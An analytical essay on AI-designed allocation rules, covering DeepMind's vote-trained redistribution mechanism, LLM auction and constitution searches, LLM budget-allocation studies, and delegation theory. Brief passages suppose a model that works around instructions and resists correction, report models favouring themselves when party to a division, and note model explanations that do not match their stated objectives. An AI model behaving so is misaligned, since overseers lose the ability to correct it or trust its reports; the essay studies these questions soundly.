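The richest player gains under the libertarian scheme but loses half of what they put in under the liberal egalitarian one. A mechanism designed to win votes from the three poorer players may therefore lead the richest player to stop contributing, which leaves less for everyone.

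Training against real people would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers simulated the players. They trained neural networks on records of earlier games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next. In pilot games, the best predictor of a player's vote was their payout from the fund divided by the coins they had started with, so each simulated player voted on that basis, with some randomness. Another network, the designer, took in the four players' coins and contributions for the current round and returned each player's share. The researchers trained the designer over 10,000 updates to win as many simulated votes as possible.

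Even this objective contains a tradeoff. One extra coin for a player who started with 2 does as much to win that player's vote as five extra coins for a player who started with 10. Koster and colleagues included this weighting because it predicted votes, not because they thought it was fair, but it affected the search just as a weight chosen for moral reasons would have.

"The most votes" also doesn't determine the rules until someone chooses a rival for them to run against. Suppose three voters are dividing 12 coins, and each votes for whichever proposal gives them more. A split of 6, 6 and 0 loses to 8, 0 and 4, which loses to 0, 5 and 7, which loses to the original split. Koster and colleagues trained the designer against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which had won a simulated tournament among a large family of schemes that included all three in the table. Training against a different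 rival might have produced a different rule.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a standard scheme, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. The learned rule received 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. Its share against the liberal egalitarian scheme was 64.5% when all players started with equal coins. When inequality was greatest, its share was 47.4%, which was not reliably different from an even split, so there is no evidence that the learned rule was more popular in that condition than the scheme it was trained to beat.

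### The threshold at about half

The learned rule mostly resembled the liberal egalitarian scheme, since it paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Suppose a player with 10 coins contributes 4, and three players with 4 coins each contribute everything. The liberal egalitarian scheme would return about 3 coins to the first player. The learned rule would return close to none, and the other three would share those coins, because the mechanism always pays out the whole fund.

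Nobody had asked for this threshold, and people seem unlikely to have arrived at it unaided. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and gave them the same objective by paying them £2 for every vote they won. In games between these human designers and the learned rule, 62.4% of new players preferred the learned rule. The designers made a different tradeoff, in that they were less willing to give the richest player very little and rewarded poorer players too little for contributing generously.

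A follow-up makes it less likely that the threshold was an accident of one search. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) started with a random mechanism and no standard scheme as a rival. In each cycle, people played two games under the same mechanism and voted for the one they preferred, so the games differed only in how people happened to behave. The researchers updated their imitation players with the new data, trained the mechanism to beat copies of itself in simulated elections, and repeated the process with new people. After seven cycles, the mechanism won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian scheme, just short of conventional statistical significance.

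This search also produced a threshold below which contributions earned almost no return. In one setting, the share of the fund that went to a rich player who contributed nothing fell from about 17% after the fourth cycle to 6.1% after the seventh. The follow-up used about a quarter as much data and did not assume that people vote based on their payout relative to their starting coins. Its model of voters could draw on the whole record of a game, including what the other players received. The two projects aren't independent, because they shared a game, a similar network and many researchers. Still, their agreement suggests that the objective and people's behaviour favoured a threshold.

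It is less clear why the threshold wins votes. Koster and colleagues interpret it as evidence that people prefer mechanisms that punish free riders. The simulated voters in their search can't have had such a preference, because each voted only on its own payout. Withholding money from low contributors could win their votes only by encouraging contributions or by leaving more for the other players.

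A test that Ward and colleagues use on trained systems could separate these explanations. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system still behaves the same way. For example, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end, so it wasn't going there to get the coin. One could likewise retrain the designer with simulated players who contribute the same amount whatever happens. The threshold was there to encourage contributions if it disappeared, and to move money to other voters if it survived.

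Either result would show how the threshold affects the objective, but not that the designer wants anything. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural test may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems. Either result would also leave the researchers in the position the seller was in before seeing the price. They intended to find a popular rule, and they learned by analysing the result that the threshold helped make it popular. They have since described the threshold with approval, which raises the separate question of whether later approval can make a tradeoff the principal's own.

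### The same objective with different simulated players

Koster and colleagues ran the search again, replacing the networks that imitated people with simulated players that learned to earn as much as possible for themselves. The objective was still to win votes. When the starting coins were unequal, this search produced a very different scheme, which paid most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the richest.

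When real people played under both schemes, the one based on imitated humans won by 57.2% to 42.8%, although the other had looked sure to win because it was meant to favour the three poorer voters in every group. Under that other scheme, the richest player quickly stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, including the poorer players. When all players had the same number of coins, the two schemes performed almost identically.

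This undermines the second premise of the argument from the maximum. The scheme based on self-interested players came from a search for the most votes, but those votes came from players who behaved differently from people. A principal who wants the support of real voters doesn't intend such a scheme, even under the description "whatever wins", because it doesn't win. Rules maximise an objective only relative to a model of the participants, and a principal who has chosen the objective may have left the choice of model to someone else.

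A defender of the argument could reply that the principal intends whatever rules do best, so the failed scheme was a mistake. That is a reasonable account of what the researchers wanted. But it means the principal can't infer from the search's result that the selected rules are the ones the principal intended, and the only way to find out was to hold the vote.

### Researchers or voters as the principal

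So far the researchers have been the principal, but Koster and colleagues' description of their method suggests that the players are. They argue that researchers may be biased or unrepresentative, and that training a system to win votes means researchers don't have to choose an objective for each problem. Balaguer and colleagues similarly say that they make no assumptions about what the mechanism's goal should be.

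Yet winning votes is itself a goal that the researchers chose. They also chose the game, the rival scheme and the voters, who were users of online work platforms in Britain and the United States. The phrase "majority rule" obscures another choice, which was to score the designer by its average number of votes rather than by the number of groups in which it won a majority. A rule that wins all four votes in 80% of groups and none in the rest scores higher than a rule that wins three votes in every group, although the second would win every election.

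The players also influenced the choice of rule, because their behaviour determined which rules scored well. If they had been happy to reward free riders, the search would probably have found a different rule. But they influenced it as customers influence what a shop sells, without giving instructions. They didn't know how either mechanism worked. Koster and colleagues explain in DeepMind's summary of the research that players knew only that one referee, A, divided the fund in the first set of rounds and another, B, in the second. Players were voting on which experience to repeat, so they could prefer B without noticing the threshold, let alone endorsing it.

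The people who judged the rule were also different from those who shaped it. The imitation players came from earlier games, and the final voters were newcomers who could accept or reject the result but not amend it. The players never met, never saw the rules and never stated a goal, so it seems more accurate to treat the researchers as the principal and satisfying a majority of the players as their goal.

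Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling any of this democratic. They describe Democratic AI as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. In their view, democracy also involves political leadership, organised groups that press their members' interests, and public deliberation. They worry that the label will dilute the concept of democracy and make it easier to replace politics with technical decisions by whoever has the data and computing power.

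Part of this objection is about the name, and changing the name wouldn't change the results. The point about deliberation is more serious because, as Sætra and colleagues note, people may change their preferences while they deliberate, and a system that adds up existing preferences leaves no room for this. If someone had explained the threshold to the players and asked whether a person who contributes 40% of their coins should get almost nothing back, some who voted for the rule might have rejected it, and others might have come to support it. We can't tell from the votes which tradeoff the players would have chosen if they had discussed it.

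The researchers have accepted much of this. In 2022 they warned that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and said they did not support government by AI. In a 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, acknowledge that researchers must decide whose preferences to sample and how to combine them. Citing Sætra and colleagues, they concede that training on votes offers "only a limited version of democracy", without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership. They add that participants may try to influence a mechanism if they know their behaviour will train it.

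Koster and colleagues think the danger to minorities is less serious in their game because the minority is the player who starts with the most. The failed scheme suggests another reason. It lost because it neglected the richest player, who could stop contributing and leave the others worse off. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection. If the fund had been a fixed sum that didn't depend on contributions, a mechanism could have won three votes out of four by giving the fourth player nothing.

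The researchers suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. Someone would have to decide which minorities to protect and how many votes to give up for them. More votes of the same kind couldn't settle those questions, because the disagreement is about how much the majority's votes should count.

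## When the designer is a language model that interprets its instructions

The searches described so far ranked rules by a number. A language model can take part in such a search by writing candidate rules as code, which are then kept or discarded based on their scores. It can also work from written instructions without a score. If a city asked a model for rules that make its rental market "fair and efficient", the result would depend on how the model interpreted those words.

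### Rules selected by a score

In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, people write most of the program that runs an auction and leave one function blank, such as the rule that picks the winner. In each round, a language model sees some earlier attempts and writes a new one. A hand-written step then repairs the result. For example, if the new function would give a bidder the object for a bid of 0.5 or 0.7 but not for 0.6, the bidder could gain by misreporting. The repair sets the price at the level above which the bidder always wins, so a bid of 0.5 no longer wins. The repaired rule's score is its average revenue over thousands of simulated auctions.

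This process rediscovered Myerson's formula for the auction with the highest revenue. If $F(v)$ is the probability that a bidder's value is at most $v$, and $f(v)$ is the probability density at $v$, the formula gives each bidder a "virtual value" of

$$v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

The object goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if every virtual value is negative. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder with value $v$ has a virtual value of $2v-1$, which is negative below one half, so the best minimum price is one half. GPT-3.5-Turbo started from a function that always returned zero and reached the formula after about 200 rounds. GPT-4o and several other models produced it in one or two, apparently because their training data included Myerson's theorem. All the models reached the same formula because the score favoured it.

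The framework also improved on a known rule for returning payments to bidders. Four bidders compete for two identical items, and their payments average 0.8 in total. There is no seller to keep the money, so the aim is to return as much of it as possible without giving anyone a reason to lie. The known rule pays each bidder half of the lowest bid among the others and returns 0.5 on average. The best generated programs returned between 0.58 and 0.59, and a neural network returned 0.63.

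The choice of language model can still affect the rules. The generated programs often used functions common in AI code, such as the S-shaped sigmoid curve, even where they may not have been the best choice. Selecting rules by score removes these functions only if they worsen the score enough, so they are most likely to survive where several rules tie or nearly tie.

A score can also select rules of conduct. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed six language-model agents on a small grid, where two teams gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least. Another copy of the model rewrote the agents' shared list of rules, or constitution, over 30 rounds to maximise

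$$\max(0,\ 0.5P+0.3V-0.2C)$$

where $P$ is progress on the projects, $V$ is the share of agents that survive, and $C$ is the frequency of aggressive acts. The winning constitution had seven rules in order of priority, starting with an instruction to deposit needed materials immediately. It scored 0.556, against 0.249 for a constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. Agents under the helpful constitution spent 62.2% of their actions on communication, compared with 0.9% under the evolved one. Nobody had asked for quiet agents, but messages used up turns. The weight on survival didn't affect this comparison, because the simulation always removed four agents and the other two survived under both constitutions.

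Kumar and colleagues also had Claude 4.5 Opus write a constitution, which scored 0.332. They conclude that a single attempt by a model can't match a search, even when the model knows the objective. But in the prompt they print, they describe the game without giving the formula and say there is no explicit winner. The constitution Claude wrote put survival first and allowed attacks only when needed to survive, which is a reasonable answer to that prompt. At least part of its low score may be due to the difference between the prompt and the formula.

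In *LLM Economist*, the language model that sets taxes receives the welfare score. Karten and colleagues chose the welfare weights and prompted the model to try different rates, then settle on those with the highest welfare. The model reached 84.9% of the highest welfare the researchers found, but only 63.0% when the prompt omitted the sentence about settling on the best rates. Removing that sentence worsened the model's performance on the researchers' objective without changing the objective.

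### A brief in words

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models the same instructions to act as mayor of a small town and assign paid tasks "fairly and efficiently" to 12 workers, which were smaller language models of varying ability. After each assignment, the mayor received figures for how unequally the tasks were distributed and how many correct answers the town got for its computing costs. In the table, equality is one minus the Gini index of tasks received, and efficiency is correct answers per unit of cost.

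| Who assigned the tasks | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| A fixed rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 |

Kimi-K2 and Hunyuan-TurboS made different tradeoffs when given the same instructions. Kimi-K2 spread the work more widely, and Hunyuan-TurboS got 46% more for its costs. GPT-5-High did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures. It relied more on the workers' test results from before the game, so it probably did worse because it misjudged the workers, not because it favored a different tradeoff.

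Shi and colleagues rank the models by equality times efficiency. On that measure the fixed rule beats all 20 models, and choosing workers at random beats 15 of them. But the brief didn't mention the product of the two, so a model didn't disobey its instructions by ranking low.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide a social budget for Spain and another for Germany, six times each. The prompt gave the total and described the country's main problems. For Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions and older people an average of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 25.6%, a difference of about $69 billion on a $390 billion budget. European governments spend 40 to 45% of their social budgets on this area, but the comparison is rough because the models' budgets also had to cover education, which the European figures leave out.

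How a question is posed can affect the answer as much as which model is asked. Suppose Maria values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and Tom values them at 35, 40 and 25. If Maria gets the third and Tom gets the first, each has something worth 35 to them, but the second object is wasted. If Maria gets the first and third and Tom gets the second, nothing is wasted, but she has 80 and he has 40. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models for the fairest division in problems like this. In one problem, 32.6% of human respondents had proposed the only exactly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. When given a menu of divisions for the same problem, however, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 80% of the time.

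Some changes in wording should change the result. When Shi and colleagues threatened penalties for high inequality, Claude Sonnet 4's equality score rose from 0.48 to 0.70, and its efficiency fell by about a quarter. This was an appropriate response, because the threat indicated that the principal cared about equality. But when the researchers limited each explanation to one sentence, DeepSeek-V3's equality score fell from 0.59 to about 0.45, even though a length limit gives no information about what the principal wants.

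Most of these models are now old, but newer ones don't necessarily match people's judgements better. In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), each model played a pirate judging its share of treasure. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with individual human answers 61% of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4 agreed 67% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because judging one's own share is a different task from dividing things among others.

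### Changing the model and keeping the brief

These results suggest a test for any principal who instructs a language model in words. The principal can give the same instructions to different models and compare the rules they select. If the rules differ, the difference did not come from the instructions.

The test requires repeated runs, because one model can give very different answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across runs. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude on Spanish pensions is much larger than this variation, at 17.7 percentage points, or more than seven times the standard deviation of either model's answers.

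A test that compares designers should change nothing except the designer. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a town with 100 language-model agents and found that replacing the model behind them changed every outcome they measured. If a tester replaced the taxpayers' model along with the tax setter's, nobody could tell which replacement had changed the taxes. Regmi and colleagues also had to adjust their software because the replacement model often produced malformed commands. A tester could mistake such failures for different values. The designer's tools can also affect which rules it chooses. *Economic World Model* (2026) describes a language model that set pension policy with the goal of raising GDP. When it could try policies in a simulator first, it chose later retirement and, from 2017 in the simulation, generally lower contributions.

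Different rules don't always mean different objectives. Two honest designers may give a seller different auctions that serve the seller equally well. The test is informative when the rules make different tradeoffs between things the principal cares about, as they do with pensions. A principal can also deliberately choose a model for its leaning, for example by comparing several models' budgets and picking the model that favours pensioners.

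Agreement between models is harder to interpret because it can have different causes. Several models reached Myerson's formula because the objective determined the answer. In the budget study, all four models allocated much less to pensions than governments do, even though both prompts mentioned ageing populations, and this may reflect similar training data. A tester should therefore also keep the model fixed and change the brief. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budgets for Spain and Germany, although the prompts described different problems. Claude's budgets changed more, with pensions falling from 25.6% to 19.7% and health rising from 22.4% to 25.7%.

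### Where the difference comes from

If the difference didn't come from the principal, it may have come from the model's own aims or its developer's training choices, or no one may have intended it.

A steady preference is only weak evidence that a model has an aim. The share Claude gave to Spanish pensions stayed between 24% and 26% in all six runs, but a habit of giving pensions a quarter of any social budget could produce the same result. Butlin's test for goals depends on what the outputs lead to, so a tester could tell the model that a separate fund already guarantees pensions. If the model had been aiming to support pensioners' incomes, it should move the money elsewhere, whereas a habit would persist. The evidence would be stronger if a model reached the same distribution in many different tasks and found ways around instructions to change it.

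GPT-4o, by contrast, chose equality from the menu but rarely produced an equal division itself. Its menu choice suggests that it may have had some preference for equality. Hosseini and Khanna report that the models tended to hand out objects one by one to people who valued them highly, which seldom produces equality. A client who asked GPT-4o for a fair division would probably have received one that GPT-4o would have rejected when choosing from a menu.

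Tracing a leaning to the developer's choices would require comparing the same model before and after a stage of training. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite a 2024 study by Rozado, in which models leaned left after developers had trained them as assistants, while models without that training gave no consistent answers. The two researchers think, however, that the budgets mainly reflect how prominent topics such as housing are in the text that models learn from. Claude and DeepSeek come from companies in different countries, yet the correlation between their Spanish budgets was 0.99, which makes it less likely that either company's agenda explains the pattern.

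Showing that the developer intended the result would take further evidence, such as a written principle or grading guide that favoured it, and a change in the model's answers when the developer revised that guide. Even deliberate training may not produce the intended result. When Han and colleagues trained two small models on people's fairness judgements, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer. A developer may be liable for an effect without having intended it.

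If nobody intended a model's leaning, it should vary with irrelevant details. Hosseini and Khanna found that the order in which they listed the goods or people affected the models' answers. The budget study may contain another example. Its twelve areas had 72 lines in total, five of them for pensions and older people. A model that split the money equally among the lines would give that area 6.9%, close to GPT-4o's 7.9%. GPT-4o's low figure may therefore reflect the form's layout more than any view about pensioners, though the layout doesn't explain Claude's 25.6%. Researchers could test the effect of layout by splitting the same area into ten lines.

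On current evidence, unintended effects of training and incidental details of format explain these differences better than the models' own aims do. That could change if researchers found a model that pursued the same distribution across many tasks and resisted correction.

### The comparison with a hired economist

Even if a model had aims of its own, the rules it designed could still serve the principal's objective, because delegating the design to something with a mind doesn't by itself make the objective the designer's. When a seller hires an economist to design an auction, people still call it the seller's auction, even though the economist has intentions of their own.

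An economist also has to interpret instructions. A client who asks for a "fair and efficient" auction lets the economist decide what that involves, and accepts that another economist might decide differently. The auction's objective stays the client's as long as the economist fills the gaps with the client's interests in mind. If the economist secretly adds a clause that favours a cousin's firm, that clause serves the economist's objective, even if the rest of the auction serves the client well.

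A language model's role can bias its decisions. When Hosseini and Khanna made models participants in the division they were deciding, the models' answers changed, sometimes in their own favour and sometimes against it. Human respondents' answers didn't change significantly. A principal should therefore be as wary of a model that designs a market and also trades in it as of an economist who does both.

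Clients can correct economists and, to some extent, models. The threat of penalties moved Claude Sonnet 4 much closer to equality. Other instructions worked less well. When Hosseini and Khanna told models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o complied in about 17% of its answers, and the other models hardly ever did. A principal who can't get the right result with words can define a score instead, which leaves less to the model's interpretation.

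The comparison is weaker when the client asks for reasons. An economist can explain which assumption led to a clause, and the client can hold the economist to that explanation later. Economists sometimes rationalise too, but models' explanations seem less dependable. Hosseini and Khanna found that the explanations often contained logical errors or didn't match the stated objective. Sometimes no client would guess the true explanation. Without the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" in the auction framework's prompt, GPT-4o no longer produced Myerson's formula at once and had to search for it.

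Clients also rely on shared background knowledge. A Spanish minister wouldn't need to tell a Spanish economist that the state has promised people their pensions, and the economist wouldn't take silence as permission to spend only 8% of the budget on them. A language model was probably trained on the same facts, but GPT-4o's budgets suggest that it may not apply them unless reminded. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, sees a possible advantage in models having no single class, nationality or biography, because people's views of fairness depend so much on their own position. That might help a model judge between rival groups, but it is less useful for working out what a particular client left unsaid.

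The comparison is weakest when one model serves many clients. Suppose 100 towns each hire a different economist, and each economist's leanings shift the share for pensions by about 5 percentage points in a random direction. The average shift will typically be about half a point, because the leanings mostly cancel out. If all the towns use one model with a 5-point leaning, the average shift is 5 points. Each town may see its own shift as a minor matter of interpretation, but together the shifts change what a whole country spends on pensioners. If the developer releases a new version with a different leaning, all 100 budgets may change, even if no town has changed its brief.

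## What makes the resulting aims the principal's own

Suppose one of those 100 towns learns that its budget gives pensions 5 percentage points more than a typical economist would have. The council never asked for this, but the councillors might study the figures, decide that pensioners should have the money, and vote to keep the budget. The extra spending would then seem to be the council's own policy, wherever it came from. One could also argue that it was the council's policy all along, because the council could have changed the budget at any time.

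There are two accounts of what makes the aims the principal's own. On the first, they become the principal's by adoption, its informed acceptance of rules it did not select. On the second, they are the principal's as long as it has residual control, the right to decide whatever the instructions left open.

### What it takes to adopt a set of rules

A principal can adopt rules whoever made them, much as the franchise holder in Panama could give Dennett's coin detector a new purpose by choosing it for a reason. Four conditions for adoption seem plausible: the principal knows what the rules are, understands the tradeoff they involve, has seen alternatives, and could refuse. Judging by hard cases, some of these conditions seem to matter more than others.

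A mayor who signs a 200-page schedule of parking charges without reading it commits the town, since other people have to be able to rely on signed documents. But the mayor has accepted only a procedure, which is to charge whatever the AI system's search recommends. If the schedule charges hospital visitors twice as much as shoppers, the mayor has no view about that. If the mayor would have approved the charges after reading them, they fit the mayor's goals, but the mayor still hasn't accepted them.

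Other principals read the rules and approve them because the score is high. In the example with two prices, a price of 2 raised the seller's average revenue from 1 to 1.02 and cost the buyer 0.51. A seller might approve that price because no other rule scores as well. She would know the rule and could refuse it, but she wouldn't know what the extra 0.02 costs the buyer, so she wouldn't have weighed that tradeoff.

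We can't require the principal to understand every effect, because by that standard no government has ever adopted a tax code. A more reasonable standard is that the principal knows about the effects that would make it reconsider. Under this standard, a seller who cares nothing for buyers can adopt the price of 2 with less information than a charity would need, because fewer effects would make the seller reconsider. More of the price's effects therefore count as the seller's own, which is not to the seller's credit.

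A false description can defeat adoption even if the principal has read everything. Suppose a firm tells a council that its parking charges will cut traffic, when they mainly raise revenue. The councillors may know every charge, have compared several schedules, and be free to say no, but they have still accepted a revenue policy in the belief that it was a traffic policy. This can happen without anyone lying. Hosseini and Khanna found that language models' explanations often didn't match the stated objective, and a council that believes such an explanation is no better informed than one deceived by a salesman. But if the firm only misstated how many simulations it ran, and no councillor would have cared, the approval stands.

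Adoption can also happen without a vote. If the seller learns in June how the price of 2 affects buyers and is still charging it a year later, the seller has accepted the tradeoff. How soon we can say this depends on how hard the rules are to change. A school district that discovers in October that its matching scheme has separated siblings may keep the assignments for the rest of the year because moving children again would be worse. Running the same scheme the following autumn would be much stronger evidence of acceptance.

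Later approval doesn't change what the principal chose earlier. Suppose the researchers behind Democratic AI decided that returning almost nothing to low contributors was right. From then on they could fairly call it their policy, but it wouldn't follow that they had chosen it when the first groups played under it. In agency law, a principal can ratify an act that its agent had no authority to perform, and courts then generally treat the act as if the principal had authorised it from the start. This settles who owes what to whom, not what the principal chose at the time, and even then ratification usually fails if the principal didn't know the important facts.

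A principal's ability to refuse a mechanism matters less than it seems to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if, unknown to them, something would have prevented them from doing otherwise. Something similar holds for adopting a mechanism. Suppose a council compares four school-matching schemes, votes enthusiastically for one, and then learns that a national law would have imposed it anyway. The scheme's aims are still the council's. Freedom to refuse matters mainly as evidence of whether the council endorses those aims, because we can infer little from its approval if it had only one supplier and a deadline the next morning.

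Seeing an alternative is closer to essential, because nobody can understand what a rule gives up without some idea of what another rule would have kept. One well-chosen alternative may be enough.

### Making the rules reviewable

Whether a principal can meet these conditions depends partly on how engineers build the search. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that the Democratic AI researchers gave their designer network no memory so that people could describe and display its policy more simply. The network could base a player's share only on the current round's four contributions, and the researchers could draw the result on a chart. With memory, it could have used 40 past and present contributions by the tenth round.

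The drawback is that a mechanism without memory can't treat a repeated free rider differently from someone who had one bad round. Tacchetti and colleagues regard the conflict between a network's power and its transparency as unsolved, and perhaps fundamental. But a principal can at least estimate how much this matters in a particular case by training a second designer with memory and seeing how many more votes it wins. If it wins 1% more, most public bodies should probably prefer the memoryless mechanism, which can be shown in a chart.

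If the rules are written as readable code, a reviewer can check exactly what they do with any bid. But seeing the tradeoff the rules make takes a calculation or a simulation, not just reading the code. Someone can understand the formula $2v-1$ for the revenue-maximising auction without realising that, with two bidders, the auction leaves the object unsold a quarter of the time.

A menu of rules shows the tradeoff directly. Take one buyer whose value for an item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Instead of returning only the price with the highest revenue, the search could return this:

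| Price | Average revenue | Buyer's average gain | Extra gain to the buyer per unit of revenue given up, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.245 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.5 |

A seller who studies the table and picks 0.4 has decided that a unit of revenue is worth giving up for 5.5 units of the buyer's gain but not for 2.2. This is a very clear case of adoption, but it still depends on who chose the table's columns. If poorer buyers lose most from a higher price, the table doesn't show it, and a seller who would have cared about that has adopted the objective less fully than it thinks.

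Rules that keep changing are harder to review. Meituan retrains one ad-auction network every day, and it could examine each day's version or approve the retraining procedure once. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, consider the same choice for American government agencies. If an agency issued an algorithm's output as a regulation, and a later run on new data gave a different answer, the agency would have to go through rulemaking again unless it could claim an exemption. It could instead issue a regulation saying that an algorithm will set the standard continuously. That would probably avoid repeated rulemaking, but they think it might conflict with the agency's duties to give reasons and be transparent. The agency would then have adopted a way of producing standards, and would be in roughly the mayor's position with respect to each resulting standard.

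### Rights over what the instructions omit

Economists who study contracts decide whose something is in a different way. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart start from the fact that no contract covers everything. Suppose a publisher pays a printing firm for 5,000 copies of a book, the book sells out, and the contract doesn't mention a second printing. If the firm owns the press, it can refuse the job or charge a high price, but if the publisher owns it, the publisher can order the extra copies. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as having these residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide every use of the asset that the contract hasn't assigned to someone else.

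They use this to explain why it matters who owns what. A party that expects to be in a weak position when a gap appears has less reason to invest beforehand, so giving control to one side strengthens its incentives and weakens the other's. One application is the insurance industry, where either the insurer or the agent who sells the policies may own the client list.

For a learned mechanism, the corresponding assets are the trained model, the data and the means to rerun the search. If a supplier keeps the model, a town may have the right to reject the supplier's parking charges but no way to produce others. The town then has a veto, which is less than residual control.

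In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply the theory to AI by treating a machine's objective as an incomplete contract. In one of their examples, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and then someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this is because law and custom supply terms that human contracts leave unwritten. They propose research on building machines that can also draw on law and custom.

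The robot differs from the printing firm in another way. When the book sells out, the publisher and the printer both know that the contract has a gap, and whoever has residual control decides what to do. A rule search fills gaps without reporting them, as with tied kidney-exchange plans, so the principal keeps the right to decide but may not know there is a decision to make.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) asks when AI agents should fill such gaps and when they should defer to people. It also discusses who should review a firm's decisions last, using a model by Zhong in which each reviewer may correct mistakes or introduce new ones. The reviewer with the highest ratio of corrections to new mistakes should go last. Suppose a person corrects 30% of wrong decisions and spoils 10% of right ones, while an AI system corrects 60% and spoils 10%. If every decision starts out wrong,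 69% end up right when the AI system goes last and 66% when the person does.

This argument is sensible where everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, such as a miscalculated payment. It doesn't apply to how much of a budget should go to pensioners, because there the last reviewer also determines what counts as right. An AI system's accuracy is no reason for a council to give it that role.

### Formal and real authority

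Residual control is a right that its holder may not exercise. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Their 1997 paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, includes a simple model of how one party can have formal authority while another has real authority.

A principal and a delegate have several possible projects, which look identical to anyone who hasn't investigated them. Some are bad enough that picking one at random is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the delegate does so independently with probability $e$. An informed principal picks its own favourite, which is worth $B$ to it. If only the delegate is informed, the delegate recommends its own favourite, which is worth a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$ to the principal,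 and the principal agrees because this beats doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of investigating, the principal can expect

$$E\,B+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

Suppose the principal is informed with probability 0.1 and the delegate with probability 0.9. The principal then makes its own choice in 10% of cases. In 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, neither is informed and nothing happens. In the remaining 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, the delegate in effect decides, although the principal has the right to overrule it every time. The principal agrees because that is the best it can do with what it knows.

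Under the model, better delegates are also likely to get less scrutiny. Suppose $B$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.9. If the delegate is informed 90% of the time, raising the principal's own chance of being informed from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its expected benefit from 82.9 to 84.8, a gain of 1.9. If the delegate is informed only half the time, the same increase raises the benefit from 50.5 to 56, a gain of 5.5. So as rule searches improve, principals will have less reason to put effort into review, and more of the real authority will pass to the search even if nobody changes the principal's rights.

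Aghion and Tirole argue that a principal may also choose to stay uninformed because people who expect their boss to overrule them stop looking for good projects. A principal that uses software to search doesn't have this reason to stay uninformed, since the software searches just as thoroughly whether or not anyone rejects its results.

The most doubtful assumption is that the principal knows $\alpha$. If a ministry knows that the delegate's favourite rules are worth 90% as much to it as its own favourites, agreeing blindly is a reasonable bet. But if the delegate is a new language model that fills gaps in a brief, the ministry may not know this figure, and it can find out only by reviewing some of the cases it hoped to skip.

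### The intelligible-principle test

American courts have had to decide how much a principal must settle before leaving the rest to an agent. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Congress may not transfer that power, but it may let agencies work out how to apply a law. Since 1928, courts have asked whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

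Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority, and must provide enough of a standard for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. The more power Congress hands over, the more guidance it must give. In practice the test is easy to pass. The Court has upheld laws that require agencies to set "just and reasonable" rates and to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health." Only two delegations have failed the test, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of some petroleum products without specifying when or why he should, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for the whole economy with little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving it.

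The 2025 case was about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue into it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets that percentage every quarter, and it was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022. A non-profit group, Consumers' Research, argued that these payments were taxes, and that Congress may not let an agency raise taxes without a numerical limit such as a cap or a rate. The statute requires only that the payments be "sufficient" for the programmes it describes.

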